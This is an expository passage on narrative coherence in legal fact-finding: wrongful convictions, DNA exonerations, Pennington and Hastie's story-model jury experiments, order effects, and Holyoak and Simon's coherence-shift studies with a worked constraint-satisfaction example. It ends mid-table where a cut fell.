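# Narrative coherence and wrongful convictions in legal fact-finding

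## How courts find facts, and what makes an account coherent

Legal fact-finding is the part of a trial in which a court decides who did what, when, and with what intention. The judge or jurors did not see the events, so they have to reconstruct them from testimony, documents and physical evidence. Psychologists who study trials have found that jurors and judges tend to accept the account whose parts fit together best, a quality they call coherence. Coherence is a sensible thing to look for, but a false account can also be coherent, and a court that accepts one may convict an innocent person.

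A coherent account can be false, as an invented case shows. A bakery loses its weekend takings from a locked safe. The bookkeeper has a key and is behind on a loan. A neighbour saw her at the back door on Sunday evening, and on Monday she paid the lender in cash. The prosecutor says that she needed money, used her key to take the cash and paid her debt. The bookkeeper says that she had come back for her phone, that her brother lent her the cash, and that she doesn't know who opened the safe. Both accounts explain the sighting and the payment, but the prosecutor's is the better story because it connects a motive to a result. It is also false, because a baker who left in the spring had copied the key and used it to steal the money. Nobody in the courtroom knows about the copy, and there is no record of it to check.

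### Who decides, and how sure they must be

In a jury trial a group of citizens without legal training decides the facts, while a judge runs the proceedings and explains the law to them. Bornstein and Greene (2011), in *Jury Decision Making*, name Australia, Canada, England, Russia, Spain and the United States among the countries that use juries in criminal cases. Elsewhere, and in many lesser cases in those same countries, judges decide the facts. The Netherlands leaves even murder to professional judges, and Sweden seats lay judges beside a professional one. The term "fact-finder" covers all of these. Swapping a jury for a judge changes less than one might expect: Bornstein and Greene put the rate at which judges agree with jury verdicts at roughly 75 to 80 percent. (That is a measure of agreement. A judge and a jury who hear the same misleading evidence can easily be wrong together.)

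Most convictions involve no trial. According to a figure cited in *Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction* (Gross and O'Brien, 2008), 95 percent of American state felony convictions in 2002 came from guilty pleas. In those cases, no fact-finder hears the two accounts side by side.

The form of a trial depends on the legal tradition. Under adversarial procedure, which England and the United States use, each side collects and presents its own evidence and the fact-finder mostly listens. *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (Griffin, 2013) describes this kind of trial as a hybrid of storytelling and argument. The lawyers begin rehearsing their rival stories during jury selection, tell them outright in opening statements, and then draw them out of their own witnesses by questioning. Cross-examination and closing speeches are closer to argument. Under inquisitorial procedure, common in continental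 Europe, the court itself leads the inquiry. The presiding judge usually questions the witnesses, and has already read a case file that police and prosecutors compiled. Reading the file spares the judge some of the confusion that jurors face, but it also means the judge first learns about the case in the investigators' order and wording.

Criminal courts in both traditions presume the defendant innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. The standard of proof sets how sure the fact-finder must be. In English-speaking countries, a criminal conviction traditionally requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", while a civil claim need only be more likely true than not. French law requires an *intime conviction*, a sincere inner certainty. Neither criminal standard is defined as a percentage.

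Under this rule, a fact-finder who merely thinks the prosecutor's story is the better of the two should acquit. The bookkeeper's version may be thin, even a little suspicious, but the court still has to ask whether the prosecution has excluded it. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington treat "not guilty" as a default verdict, which a juror will probably choose if the accepted story leaves any required element of the crime in reasonable doubt.

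A verdict can be correct in law without matching the facts. Griffin separates legal truth, the outcome that the rules and the admitted evidence require, from factual truth. If the prosecution fails to meet its burden of proof, "not guilty" is the right legal answer even if the defendant did poison his wife. Courts also exclude some evidence that bears directly on the facts, such as a sincere confession that police obtained unconstitutionally. An outsider can therefore infer little about innocence from an acquittal. A conviction is a much stronger claim about what happened, and the rest of the subject depends on how often that claim is false.

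### Why the evidence needs a story

Jurors receive a large amount of evidence, often over several days, in which, as Hastie and Pennington describe it, witnesses and exhibits provide pieces of a historical puzzle in jumbled order. They may hear the prosecution's and the defence's versions of the same event at widely separated points in the trial. The evidence also has gaps. Often no available witness saw some critical moment, and the court seldom hears much about what people felt or wanted, partly because the rules of evidence exclude it.

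The pieces of evidence also depend on one another. In the bakery case, the lender might testify on the first day and the brother on the fourth. If the jurors believe the brother, the cash payment is innocent. If they don't, it looks like the proceeds of theft, and the brother looks like a man who lies for his sister. Jurors therefore can't settle what the payment means on the first day. The fact-finder has to fit the evidence together, and Hastie and Pennington's story model holds that the result is usually a causal story.

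### The parts of coherence

Hastie and Pennington treat coherence as a combination of three judgments. The first is completeness, or how far a story has all the parts people expect: an event that starts it, a goal, actions and consequences. The prosecutor's account of the bakery theft has all of these parts, but the bookkeeper's is incomplete because she cannot say who took the money or how.

Consistency means that the parts of an account do not contradict each other. The prosecutor's account would be inconsistent if it claimed that the bookkeeper planned the theft for weeks and also that she acted on a sudden impulse. Plausibility is the fit between the story and what the fact-finder already believes about how such things happen. According to Hastie and Pennington, jurors judge it mainly by comparing the story with similar stories and events they know. For example, they may find it plausible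 that someone in debt would steal because they have heard of such cases. Plausibility therefore varies with the audience, and a true account of an unusual event is less likely to seem plausible.

Coverage, a separate criterion, is the extent to which the story accounts for the evidence before the court. Suppose the safe's electronic log shows that someone opened it at eleven on Sunday night, and a bus company's camera shows the bookkeeper on the far side of town at that time. The prosecutor's story is as complete, consistent and plausible as before, but it doesn't explain the log. Hastie and Pennington also list uniqueness, which depends on whether the juror has a rival story in mind. A second coherent story leaves a juror less certain, even if it does nothing to change the first.

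Griffin opens her article with the case of Julie Jensen, who died in Wisconsin in 1998 after swallowing ethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. Ten days earlier she had given a neighbour a sealed letter for the police, in case anything happened to her. In it she named her husband Mark as the first suspect and denied that she was suicidal. The prosecution read the letter as the words of a frightened woman. The defence argued that Julie, in despair over Mark's affair, wrote it to frame him and then killed herself. The jurors at the 2008 trial accepted the prosecution's reading, and one of them called the letter a "clear road map" to conviction. Courts later threw out that conviction because of the letter, and in 2023 a second jury, which had not seen it, convicted Mark again. The prosecution's story may well be true, but the letter could not show that by fitting it, because it fitted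 the defence's story too.

Coherence tells a court something about truth, because an account that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere and an implausible one describes something that seldom happens. But many accounts can be both consistent and plausible, and at most one of them is right. *A Twice-Told Tale* (Rideout, 2013) quotes the legal scholar Bernard Jackson, who went further and held that the plausibility of stories has little to do with whether they are true. That seems too strong as a general rule, but it is much closer to correct when the person telling the story already knows the evidence. Such a person can keep adjusting the story until it fits, so a good fit shows mainly that the story was adjusted. An innocent defendant who was elsewhere does not have that freedom and may have nothing to offer except "I don't know".

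### Wrongful convictions and how they come undone

A wrongful conviction here means the conviction of a person for a crime they did not commit. Either someone else committed the crime or there was no crime at all, as when an accident looked like a murder or police planted drugs. No-crime cases are common among the wrongful convictions that come to light. The National Registry of Exonerations, a database of American cases since 1989, classed 51 of the 147 exonerations in its *2024 Annual Report* as no-crime cases. For 2025 the figure was 31 of 97, according to the extracts from the next annual report that Levy (2026) reproduces in *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*.

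The ordinary remedy for a bad verdict is an appeal to a higher court, but appeal courts mostly look for errors of law or procedure and are reluctant to decide the facts again. Roach (2025), in *The United States*, cites a 1957 explanation by the American appellate judge Jerome Frank and his co-author Barbara Frank that the upper court must treat the government's witnesses as truthful, even if it suspects that they lied or were mistaken. Courts also value finality, the principle that a case must end at some point. Countries differ in what a convicted person with new evidence must show. English courts ask whether the conviction is unsafe, which leaves room for doubt, whereas American courts, as Roach describes them, have come to look for proof of innocence.

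Exoneration is the official clearing of a convicted person after new evidence of innocence appears. This roughly follows the short definition in the National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data*. In *Exonerations in the United States 1989 Through 2003*, Gross, Jacoby and colleagues (2005) found 340 cases. Courts dismissed the charges in 263, governors or other officials granted pardons in 42, and juries or judges acquitted the defendants at retrials in 31. In the remaining four, states acknowledged the innocence of prisoners who had already died. Roach reports that the Registry had more than 3,600 cases by the end of 2024.

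The word "exoneration" still causes disputes. NYU Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026), a conversation with two lawyers who have run prosecutors' units for reviewing old convictions, traces nearly every difficulty to the lack of a universal definition. A prosecutor may agree to undo a conviction because the trial was unfair, without believing the prisoner innocent. Gross and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, but acknowledge that a few of the 340 people on their list may have been involved in the crimes. They were also certain that the list left out many innocent people, "no doubt thousands".

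### Ground truth, and what DNA could supply

Ground truth means what really happened, established independently of the verdict being examined. Courts almost never have it. As Gross and O'Brien write, "There are no answers at the back of the book." They compare false convictions with early Alzheimer's disease, which may show no symptoms during life but will be revealed by an autopsy. No comparable test exists for guilt. Jury researchers mostly settle for asking whether a verdict was reasonable given the evidence. Bornstein and Greene point out that almost every jury verdict meets this standard, because lopsided cases tend to end in a plea or a dismissal before they reach a jury.

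DNA testing offered a way around this for one group of old cases. Suppose the police kept a sample of a rapist's semen. If its DNA profile differs from the convicted man's, someone else left it, and the police may find his name in a database of known offenders. The result doesn't depend on the eyewitness, the confession or the prosecutor's story. On 14 August 1989 a Chicago court vacated Gary Dotson's ten-year-old rape conviction, and Gross and colleagues call him the first prisoner cleared by DNA technology. His accuser had already taken back her testimony and said that she had made up the rape, but according to a booklet by the Innocence Project, an American organisation that seeks DNA tests for prisoners, the test didn't clear him until four years later.

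Another case could also be considered the first. The Innocence Project's *David Vasquez* page describes a man who pleaded guilty to a murder in Virginia and was pardoned on 4 January 1989. The DNA test on hair from his own case was inconclusive, so DNA did not clear him directly, but tests in other crimes committed in the same manner pointed to another man. An FBI report also attributed the murder to that man.

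The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* lists 375 people exonerated by DNA evidence up to 2020 and 165 actual assailants whom investigators identified. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has since brought the national count of exonerations to 455. These are the best-documented judicial errors, and much of what researchers know about false confessions and mistaken witnesses comes from them.

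DNA exonerations are an unusual sample, though, because DNA helps when the culprit left biological material and identifying its source settles who committed the crime. That is true of many rapes by strangers but few other crimes. Gross and colleagues show how far this skews the record by comparing rape with robbery. American police made about 77,000 arrests for robbery in 2002 and about 20,000 for rape. Strangers commit around three quarters of robberies but only a third of rapes, and mistaken identification happens almost only with strangers. One would therefore expect far more innocent people among convicted robbers than among convicted rapists. An earlier study, covering 1900 to 1983, had found that robberies made up more than half of all known misidentifications. Yet the list of exonerations from 1989 to 2003 has 121 for rape, 105 of them with DNA evidence, and six for robbery, none with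 DNA evidence. Gross (2017), in *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know*, repeated the comparison on a larger set and found 259 rape exonerations and 100 robbery exonerations. He estimated that if DNA could identify robbers as well as it identifies rapists, there might be more than 800 robbery exonerations.

Even in a rape case, DNA can clear someone only if the sample survives. The Innocence Project found that, of the cases it closed between 2004 and mid-2015, it closed 29 percent because the evidence was lost or destroyed. Edward Carter, whose case Gross recounts, asked for a DNA test some thirty years after a Detroit court convicted him of rape, but the authorities had destroyed the material. He went free in 2010 only because a curious police officer sent old fingerprints from the scene to the FBI. Guilty pleas are also scarce among people exonerated by DNA. Only 44 of the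 first 375, about 12 percent, had pleaded guilty, although pleas produce nearly all convictions in the United States. And DNA can rarely help establish whether a fire was arson or a baby's death was a killing.

Gross and O'Brien raise a further problem that would remain even if the sample were representative. Nearly nine in ten rape exonerations up to 2003 involved a mistaken eyewitness, but prosecutors seldom bring a rape case unless the victim can identify the defendant, so most of the guilty men in prison for rape had an eyewitness against them too. Gross and O'Brien could not tell whether a feature of a case, such as a suggestive police lineup, predicts error, because they did not know how often it also occurred in comparable cases where the court convicted the right man.

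## The story model: mock-jury experiments by Pennington and Hastie

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, two American psychologists, developed the story model in the 1980s. They tested it on mock jurors, people who hear a simulated trial and give a verdict with no legal force. Their best-known experiments all use one case, taken from the transcript of a real murder trial, Commonwealth v. Johnson. A man named Caldwell threatened the defendant, Johnson, with a razor in a bar. Johnson left, came back later with a knife, and killed Caldwell in a fight. The jurors had to decide whether this was murder or self-defence.

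### From testimony to verdict

According to the model, a juror first builds a story from the testimony, general knowledge of how similar events usually go, and knowledge of what parts a story needs. Those parts include states of mind such as fear, and each part can contain a smaller episode. If the testimony leaves out a part, the juror notices the gap and infers what is missing. In the Johnson case, the large gap was that the testimony didn't explain why Johnson went back to the bar.

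Pennington and Hastie (1980), in *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning*, mapped two jurors' stories of the case against Johnson. The first juror was firm that Johnson was guilty of first-degree murder. In this juror's story, Caldwell humiliated Johnson, who wanted revenge, went home for his knife and returned to find his attacker. The juror argued partly from imagining being threatened with a razor, and would never have gone back to the bar except for revenge. The second juror was just as firm that Johnson acted in self-defence. In this juror's story, Johnson was afraid and meant to stay at home, out of trouble, until a friend suggested going back for a drink. He took the knife to scare Caldwell off if they met.

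Both stories contain virtually the same episodes: the threat, the time at home, the knife, the return. They differ almost entirely on motive, which determines whether the defendant picked up the knife to commit murder or because he was frightened and wanted protection. An article from Alaska's Geophysical Institute on Pennington's work describes how a juror's own background could affect this part of the story. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that the defendant had gone home to fetch the knife, which suggested premeditation. Working-class jurors more readily accepted that a man might routinely carry one.

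The juror's next task is to learn the possible verdicts. The judge explains them once, in abstract language, at the end of the trial. Pennington and Hastie propose that jurors store each verdict as a list of required features, covering the person's identity and state of mind, the circumstances and the actions. For instance, first-degree murder requires premeditation, and self-defence requires that the defendant first tried every means of avoiding the fight. Jurors also arrive with their own ideas of what these crimes look like, which can interfere with learning the legal definitions. Hastie and Pennington give the example of kidnapping, which makes many people think of a stolen child and a ransom note. Acts that are legally kidnapping but don't resemble that picture lead to fewer convictions.

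The juror then looks for the best match between the story and the lists. For example, a juror who believes Caldwell had Johnson "pinned against a wall" must decide whether this meets the legal requirement that Johnson was "unable to escape". Jurors often worked out what a legal phrase meant by imagining what the defendant could have done, and this sometimes misled them. Many concluded that if Johnson had really exhausted all means of avoiding combat, he would never have been at the bar. On that reading, he lost his right to self-defence by going there, which Hastie and Pennington call an inappropriate interpretation.

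A juror's confidence depends on the story's coverage of the evidence, its coherence, its uniqueness and its fit with the chosen verdict. The revenge story easily explains the knife and the return to the bar, but not the friend's invitation as easily. It loses uniqueness if the juror can also picture Johnson as frightened. And if Johnson wanted revenge but hadn't decided to kill, even a convincing story would fit first-degree murder poorly. A story can do well on all four criteria while resting on a witness who is lying. Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors who judge this way will give too little weight to witnesses' credibility and to how strongly each inference follows.

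### Interviews and a memory test

The model began as a description of what jurors said. For the 1980 paper, Pennington and Hastie showed sixty people from a Boston jury pool a three-hour filmed re-enactment of the trial. Each person reached a verdict alone and then talked aloud about the case. *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986) then reported an interview study, also with people from jury pools. These jurors organised the evidence as stories rather than, for example, as lists of arguments for and against guilt. People who chose different verdicts had built different stories. They did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts or how strictly they applied them, so the disagreement seemed to arise while they were making sense of the evidence.

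Interviews are weak evidence for the story model. People explain things by telling stories, so someone asked to explain a verdict may well produce one for that reason. In their chapter for *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Pennington and Hastie concede that the interviews could not establish whether jurors build stories without prompting or whether the stories affect the verdict.

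In 1988 Pennington and Hastie published an experiment on the first of these doubts. OnFiction, a blog on the psychology of fiction, summarises it. Participants read 119 statements of evidence from the Johnson case, gave a verdict, and then took an unannounced memory test in which they had to say which sentences had been part of the evidence. Those who had voted guilty recognised more sentences from the prosecution's story than those who had voted not guilty. They also wrongly recognised more sentences that followed naturally from that story but had never been in the evidence. Those who had voted not guilty showed the same pattern for the defence's story.

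Nobody had asked these people for a story, but their false memories indicate that they had built one and could no longer separate what they had read from what they had inferred. But the memory test came after the verdict, and the results would look the same if people decided on instinct and only then assembled a story to justify the decision.

### The order experiment

To test whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie made one story easier to build than another by rearranging the sentences without changing the evidence. They first reported the experiment in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987), then in a journal in 1988. The participants, 130 college students, listened to a tape of 100 sentences, fifty for the prosecution and fifty for the defence. They then heard a judge's instructions and chose between murder and not guilty.

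Each side's fifty sentences came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the sequence in which witnesses had given them at the real trial. The witness-order evidence in the memory experiment, for example, opens with a police sergeant on foot patrol who hears loud voices from the bar and sees Johnson and Caldwell outside. A listener therefore starts at the fight and has to work backwards to find out what led to it.

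Combining the two arrangements for each side gave four versions of the tape. The percentages are the shares of students who chose the murder verdict.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate differs by 47 percentage points between the two extremes, although every student heard the same hundred sentences. If the groups were about equal in size, each had 32 or 33 students, so the gap is far too large to attribute to chance. The rates in the other two groups, 59 and 63 percent, differ by little more than one student, which is too small a difference to interpret. Each side did better when its own evidence was in story order, whichever order the other side used.

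The theory seems less able to explain why students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, whichever verdict they chose. By Pennington and Hastie's own account of uniqueness, two easily built stories should leave a juror less certain. They had not predicted the result, but took it as further support for the idea that the strength of the rival story matters. Perhaps the students felt sure because the whole case was easy to follow, which would not make their verdicts more likely to be right.

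In 1992 Pennington and Hastie published three more experiments, the first of which bears on another possible objection, that evidence in chronological order is easier to remember and people vote for the side whose evidence they remember better. Making a story easier or harder to build again changed the verdicts, but memory for the evidence was equivalent in all conditions. The ease of building a story also changed how much effect information about a witness's credibility had. The same reason for doubting a witness can therefore count for more or less depending on how readily the rest of the evidence forms a story.

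### Judging at the end or item by item

The other two experiments of 1992 compared the story model with mathematical accounts of judgment. In a Bayesian account, the juror starts with some odds of guilt and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence, which is how much more probable that item is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × ratio of item 1 × ratio of item 2 × …

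Each ratio has to allow for what the earlier items have already shown. If it does, the order makes no difference to the result.

Under an anchor-and-adjust rule, the juror holds a current estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new item, so the order of the items matters. Suppose a juror starts at 50 percent and always moves half the distance. One item points to 90 percent and another to 10. If the incriminating item comes first, the estimate rises to 70 and then falls to 40. If it comes second, the estimate falls to 30 and then rises to 60. The last item heard has the larger effect, which psychologists call recency. Primacy is the opposite, a larger effect for the first item.

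Pennington and Hastie found that the story model described people better than either mathematical account when they gave one overall judgment at the end of the case. When people gave a judgment after each block of evidence, an anchor-and-adjust rule described them well. The completeness of a story also had more influence in the conditions that encouraged people to build one. Real jurors are closer to the first situation, since they normally vote only after hearing everything, and this gives the model some support. But the results also show that story-building is one of several ways of judging evidence, and that a change of procedure can discourage it.

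Hastie and Pennington accept that models which weigh and add items of evidence can predict verdicts reasonably well, but object that these models explain little about how jurors understand testimony or decide whom to believe. They suggest that such models and the story model might complement each other. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) cites a finding by McKenzie, Lee and Chen that mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts when the defence offered a weak story than when it offered none. A simple adding model would not easily explain this, because in such a model any exculpatory evidence, however thin, should count slightly against guilt. A weak story seems to make the prosecution's look better by comparison, which puts an innocent defendant whose true account is thin at a disadvantage.

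### Which side speaks last

Much other research on the order of evidence instead examines whether it helps to go first or last, and the results are mixed. *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (D. C. Pennington, 1982, not Nancy Pennington) reported a primacy effect in a simulated trial, with the most guilty verdicts when the strongest incriminating witnesses and testimony came first. Many later studies have found a recency effect.

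Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020), in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, tested whether the order of evidence affects judgments in two studies with 221 and 332 participants. Coherence theories had usually predicted primacy, in which early evidence creates a first impression and people then interpret later evidence to fit it. They do so through a coherence shift, changing how they rate separate items of evidence to agree with the emerging conclusion. In the first study, as described in Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion*, a company accused an employee of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, and a confident eyewitness placed the man at the scene, but someone had also seen him soon afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in the time. Some participants received the incriminating evidence first and the exculpatory evidence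 last, while others received a balanced mixture. Halfway through, the researchers asked some participants in each group which way they were leaning.

Participants who had seen only incriminating evidence so far leaned strongly towards guilt. But by the end, only 32 percent of the group that saw this evidence first convicted, compared with 40 percent of the group that saw the evidence in a balanced order. Stating a leaning did not make the first impression last any longer. Coherence effects appeared, but neither the order of the evidence nor the stated leaning changed their size, and they did not explain the recency effect. Engel and colleagues suggest that coherence-based models may have to give more weight to what people hear last.

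Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), asked whether the way people judge evidence could explain the mixed results. Their case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whom a jury convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Each side had four items of evidence. About half of the 159 online participants gave a judgment after every item, and the rest gave one after reading each side's full set.

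Among those who judged step by step, the average final estimate of guilt was 67 percent when the prosecution came last and 48 percent when the defence did. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Among those who judged whole sets, the order made no detectable difference. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's all at once, and again there was no reliable difference (about 61 percent against 55). Recency seems to occur only when people process the last stretch of evidence piece by piece. Qiao and Lagnado think that people who judged that evidence all at once may have been building a story from the whole. That is plausible, but their studies did not record what stories people told, and with around forty people in each group, they could have missed a modest order effect. Their result also fits poorly with that of Engel and colleagues,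 whose participants showed recency whether or not anyone had asked them for an early opinion.

Qiao and Lagnado also compared each person's answers with what Bayes' rule implied, given that person's own ratings of the evidence. The step-by-step judgments roughly followed the rule, unlike in the 1992 findings. People who judged a set of evidence as a whole departed from the rule most clearly when the defence came last. In that condition of the first study, their average estimate of guilt was 50 percent, whereas their own ratings implied 63 percent. The step-by-step group still showed an order effect, perhaps because people rated the strength of the same item differently depending on what they had already heard, or because small departures from the rule added up.

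None of this contradicts the 1988 order experiment, because the researchers varied different things. Pennington and Hastie always put the prosecution first and rearranged the sentences within each side's case, which in the Johnson case determines whether a juror hears about the razor before or after the stabbing. Qiao and Lagnado swapped the two sides and kept the order within each side the same. A juror who waits until the end to fit everything together may not care which side spoke last, but will still find it easier to reconstruct events that each side has told in sequence.

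### How far the results reach

The tape was only a hundred sentences long, while a murder trial can last a week, and it isn't clear whether the order of evidence would matter more or less in a real trial. A longer trial gives jurors more to reassemble, so a scrambled order might do more damage. But the tape contained only evidence and the judge's instructions. In court, a lawyer whose witnesses appear in an awkward order can still tell the whole story in the opening statement, and Hastie reports that this makes a verdict that matches the story more likely.

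The reliance on students matters less for the basic claim that jurors tell stories, because the interview studies used people from real jury pools. Almost all of those jurors followed the pattern, although a few skipped some steps. Hastie later had twenty students think aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages in civil cases. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, three worked through the legal requirements, and two fitted neither description. Only one of the twenty fully considered every requirement the judge listed, so most were less careful than the jurors described in the later steps of the model. The exact percentages from the order experiment come from students alone, so there is no reason to expect a real jury to reproduce them.

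A larger omission is deliberation. The model concerns how individual jurors reach a decision before they deliberate, as Pennington and Hastie (1993) explain in *The story model for juror decision making*. Real jurors argue with each other, and a lone juror who has built the self-defence story can tell it to the other eleven. That might protect a defendant, or the majority's story might win, and the experiments cannot show which is more common. Pennington and Hastie add that they had not studied cases likely to provoke prejudice or strong emotion, such as extremely violent or racially charged crimes.

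Pennington and Hastie also briefly studied four trial judges, who worked through two of the cases that the mock jurors had seen. The judges too seemed to build stories, but they knew from the start what each verdict required and looked for evidence on those points. They also spent much more time than the jurors did on the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference. At the end they tended to compare the case with earlier ones they remembered, remarking, for example, that this was a typical barroom brawl and therefore wouldn't be first-degree murder.

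Four judges and two cases are enough to suggest a hypothesis but not to support it, and Hastie and Pennington themselves call the exercise a pilot. It doesn't show that the extra attention to credibility led to more accurate verdicts, or that other judges work in the same way. There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether the order of evidence matters. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of real cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and lay people. Order affected every group, and the researchers found no sign that it affected the professionals less than the lay people.

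## The Quest experiments: how a verdict changes the reading of the evidence

Pennington and Hastie's order experiment showed that the arrangement of the evidence can change the verdict. A verdict can also change how people read the evidence. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this by asking students to rate a set of arguments twice, once before they heard of any dispute and again after they decided a case that depended on the same arguments.

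### Quest against Smith

Quest was an invented software company in financial trouble. Jack Smith, a dissatisfied shareholder, posted a negative message about the company's prospects on an electronic bulletin board for investors. The share price collapsed and the company went bankrupt. It later emerged that Quest had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it. Quest sued Smith for libel, and the students played the judge. Nobody disputed these facts, but the two sides disagreed on six points.

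| Point | Quest's argument | Smith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The message was unfounded | It was well founded |
| Cause | The message ruined the company | Bad management ruined it |
| Motive | Smith was vindictive | He wanted to protect other investors |
| Regulation | He broke a company rule on warning the management first | He complied with the rule |
| Speech | Society should regulate speech on the Internet | Society benefits from free speech there |
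| Analogy | The Internet is like a newspaper, which libel law covers | It is like a telephone system, which libel law does not cover |

For the first set of ratings, the students read short, separate descriptions of other companies, other people and general policy questions, each matching one of the six points. The students rated their agreement from −5 to 5. Holyoak and Simon then converted the answers so that a positive score always favoured Quest.

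The main analysis of the first experiment covered 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before the case, those who would decide for Quest had an average score of 0.37, and those who would decide for Smith −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Each group moved only a little over one point on an eleven-point scale, but the gap between them grew fivefold. Although the students split almost evenly, three quarters of them rated their confidence at one of the top two levels.

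The correlations changed more dramatically. Six points and a verdict make 21 pairs, and only two of the 21 correlations were significantly positive in the first ratings, compared with 20 after the verdict. The correlation between students' views on whether the message had caused Quest's collapse and their preference for the newspaper analogy went from −0.30 to 0.53, although the cause of the collapse has no bearing on what the Internet resembles. The students also mildly favoured both analogies at first, but by the end they treated them as rivals and rejected the one that the losing side had used.

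This pattern is hard to explain if the students only thought harder about each argument the second time. A student who reassessed each argument separately and then added up the results would reach a verdict that matched most of the arguments, but there would be no reason for the student's assessments to become more consistent with one another.

In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed one fact. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a record of honest concern about the companies he invested in, and the other half that he had a record of unscrupulous manipulation. Only 28 percent of the first group decided against Smith, compared with 78 percent of the second. His record also changed ratings of whether the message was true and whether it had caused the collapse. The students then decided a second case, about bonuses at an Internet company, in which the newspaper and telephone analogies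 came up again. Smith's record had a small but detectable influence even on who they thought deserved credit for that company's profits, though it had no reliable effect on their verdicts in that case.

About half an hour after giving their first ratings, the students had to recall them. They remembered these ratings as closer to their new opinions than they had been, and a student's current rating predicted the recalled rating better than the original rating did. People whose memory works like this will have trouble noticing that they have changed their minds.

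### A network that settles

Holyoak and Simon explain these coherence shifts by constraint satisfaction, a process in which many connected beliefs adjust to one another until they fit. Social psychologists had proposed since the 1940s that people seek consistency among their beliefs. *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) recounts that these early theories did not produce a general account of how people form attitudes and make decisions. The theories also mostly dealt with two or three beliefs at a time, whereas a computer model can handle a whole case.

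In such a model each proposition is a node. Its activation, a number between −1 and 1, stands for how far the person accepts or rejects it. Two propositions that support each other have a positive link, and two that conflict have a negative one. Links work in both directions, so an argument raises the verdict it supports and the verdict raises the argument. In every cycle each node receives a net input, which is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. The node then changes as follows:

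if the net input is positive: new activation = 0.95 × old + net input × (1 − old)

if the net input is negative: new activation = 0.95 × old + net input × (old + 1)

The factor 0.95 means that a node loses 5 percent of its activation per cycle unless input from its neighbours makes up the loss. The last bracket slows the change in activation as it approaches 1 or −1. McClelland and Rumelhart devised this rule in 1981 for a model of how people recognise letters and words.

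A network of five nodes can be worked through by hand. Three are arguments ("regulate the Internet", "it is like a newspaper", "it is like a telephone") and two are verdicts (for Quest and for Smith). The first two arguments support Quest and the third supports Smith. The two analogies conflict, and so do the two verdicts. Let every supporting link have a weight of 0.2 and every conflicting link −0.2. The imagined judge starts with a slight preference for regulation (0.10) and no opinion on anything else.

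In the first cycle, only the Quest verdict receives any input, 0.2 × 0.10, so it rises to 0.02. In the second cycle, it passes 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 to the newspaper argument and −0.004 to the Smith verdict. It also rises to 0.038, because it still receives input from the preference for regulation. In the third cycle, the telephone argument falls below zero for the first time, because both of its neighbours now send it negative input. From then on, every node pushes the others further in the direction they are already moving.

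| Cycle | Regulate | Newspaper | Telephone | Quest wins | Smith wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.56 | 0.71 | −0.60 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.83 | −0.82 | 0.89 | −0.83 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.88 | 0.91 | −0.88 |

By cycle 40 the numbers have stopped changing to two decimal places. The judge is now nearly certain that Quest should win and that the Internet is like a newspaper, although the judge has received no new information about newspapers. A starting preference of 0.01 would lead to the same final values, but later, and a preference of −0.10 would produce the same table with every sign reversed. The judge's final confidence therefore comes from the links, and the starting preference determines only which side the judge favors.

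Holyoak and Simon ran a larger version with all twelve arguments, weaker links between arguments and verdicts, and permanent links to prior beliefs. Their imaginary judge began slightly more opposed to Internet regulation than to anything else and ended with an activation of 0.92 for Smith. They chose this starting bias because, in the first experiment, agreement that the law ought to regulate Internet communications was the only early rating that predicted the verdict.

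The simulation shows that such a process can produce the pattern, but not that people's minds work this way. Holyoak and Simon designed the network themselves and did not try to match the students' exact ratings. They also note that other models of the same kind could do equally well. The evidence for the shifts doesn't depend on the model being right.

### Shifts without a decision

Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, held that people re-evaluate the alternatives only after committing to one. If so, people would be shifting their ratings to justify a verdict they had reached for other reasons. Holyoak and Simon already had evidence against this. They had told some students to withhold judgment until another judge ruled in a related case, and these students' ratings shifted while they waited. But Holyoak and Simon had first asked them which way they were leaning,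 which might have felt like a decision.

Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, therefore asked half the students for their leaning only after they had rated the arguments. The timing made no difference to the shift. In two further experiments, students read the Quest case without knowing they would have to judge it. Some had to memorise the arguments. Others expected either to explain them to another student or to receive a fuller account later. The table shows the difference in average score between students who later sided with Quest and those who later sided with Smith.

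| Task while reading | Students | Before the case | After reading | After the verdict |
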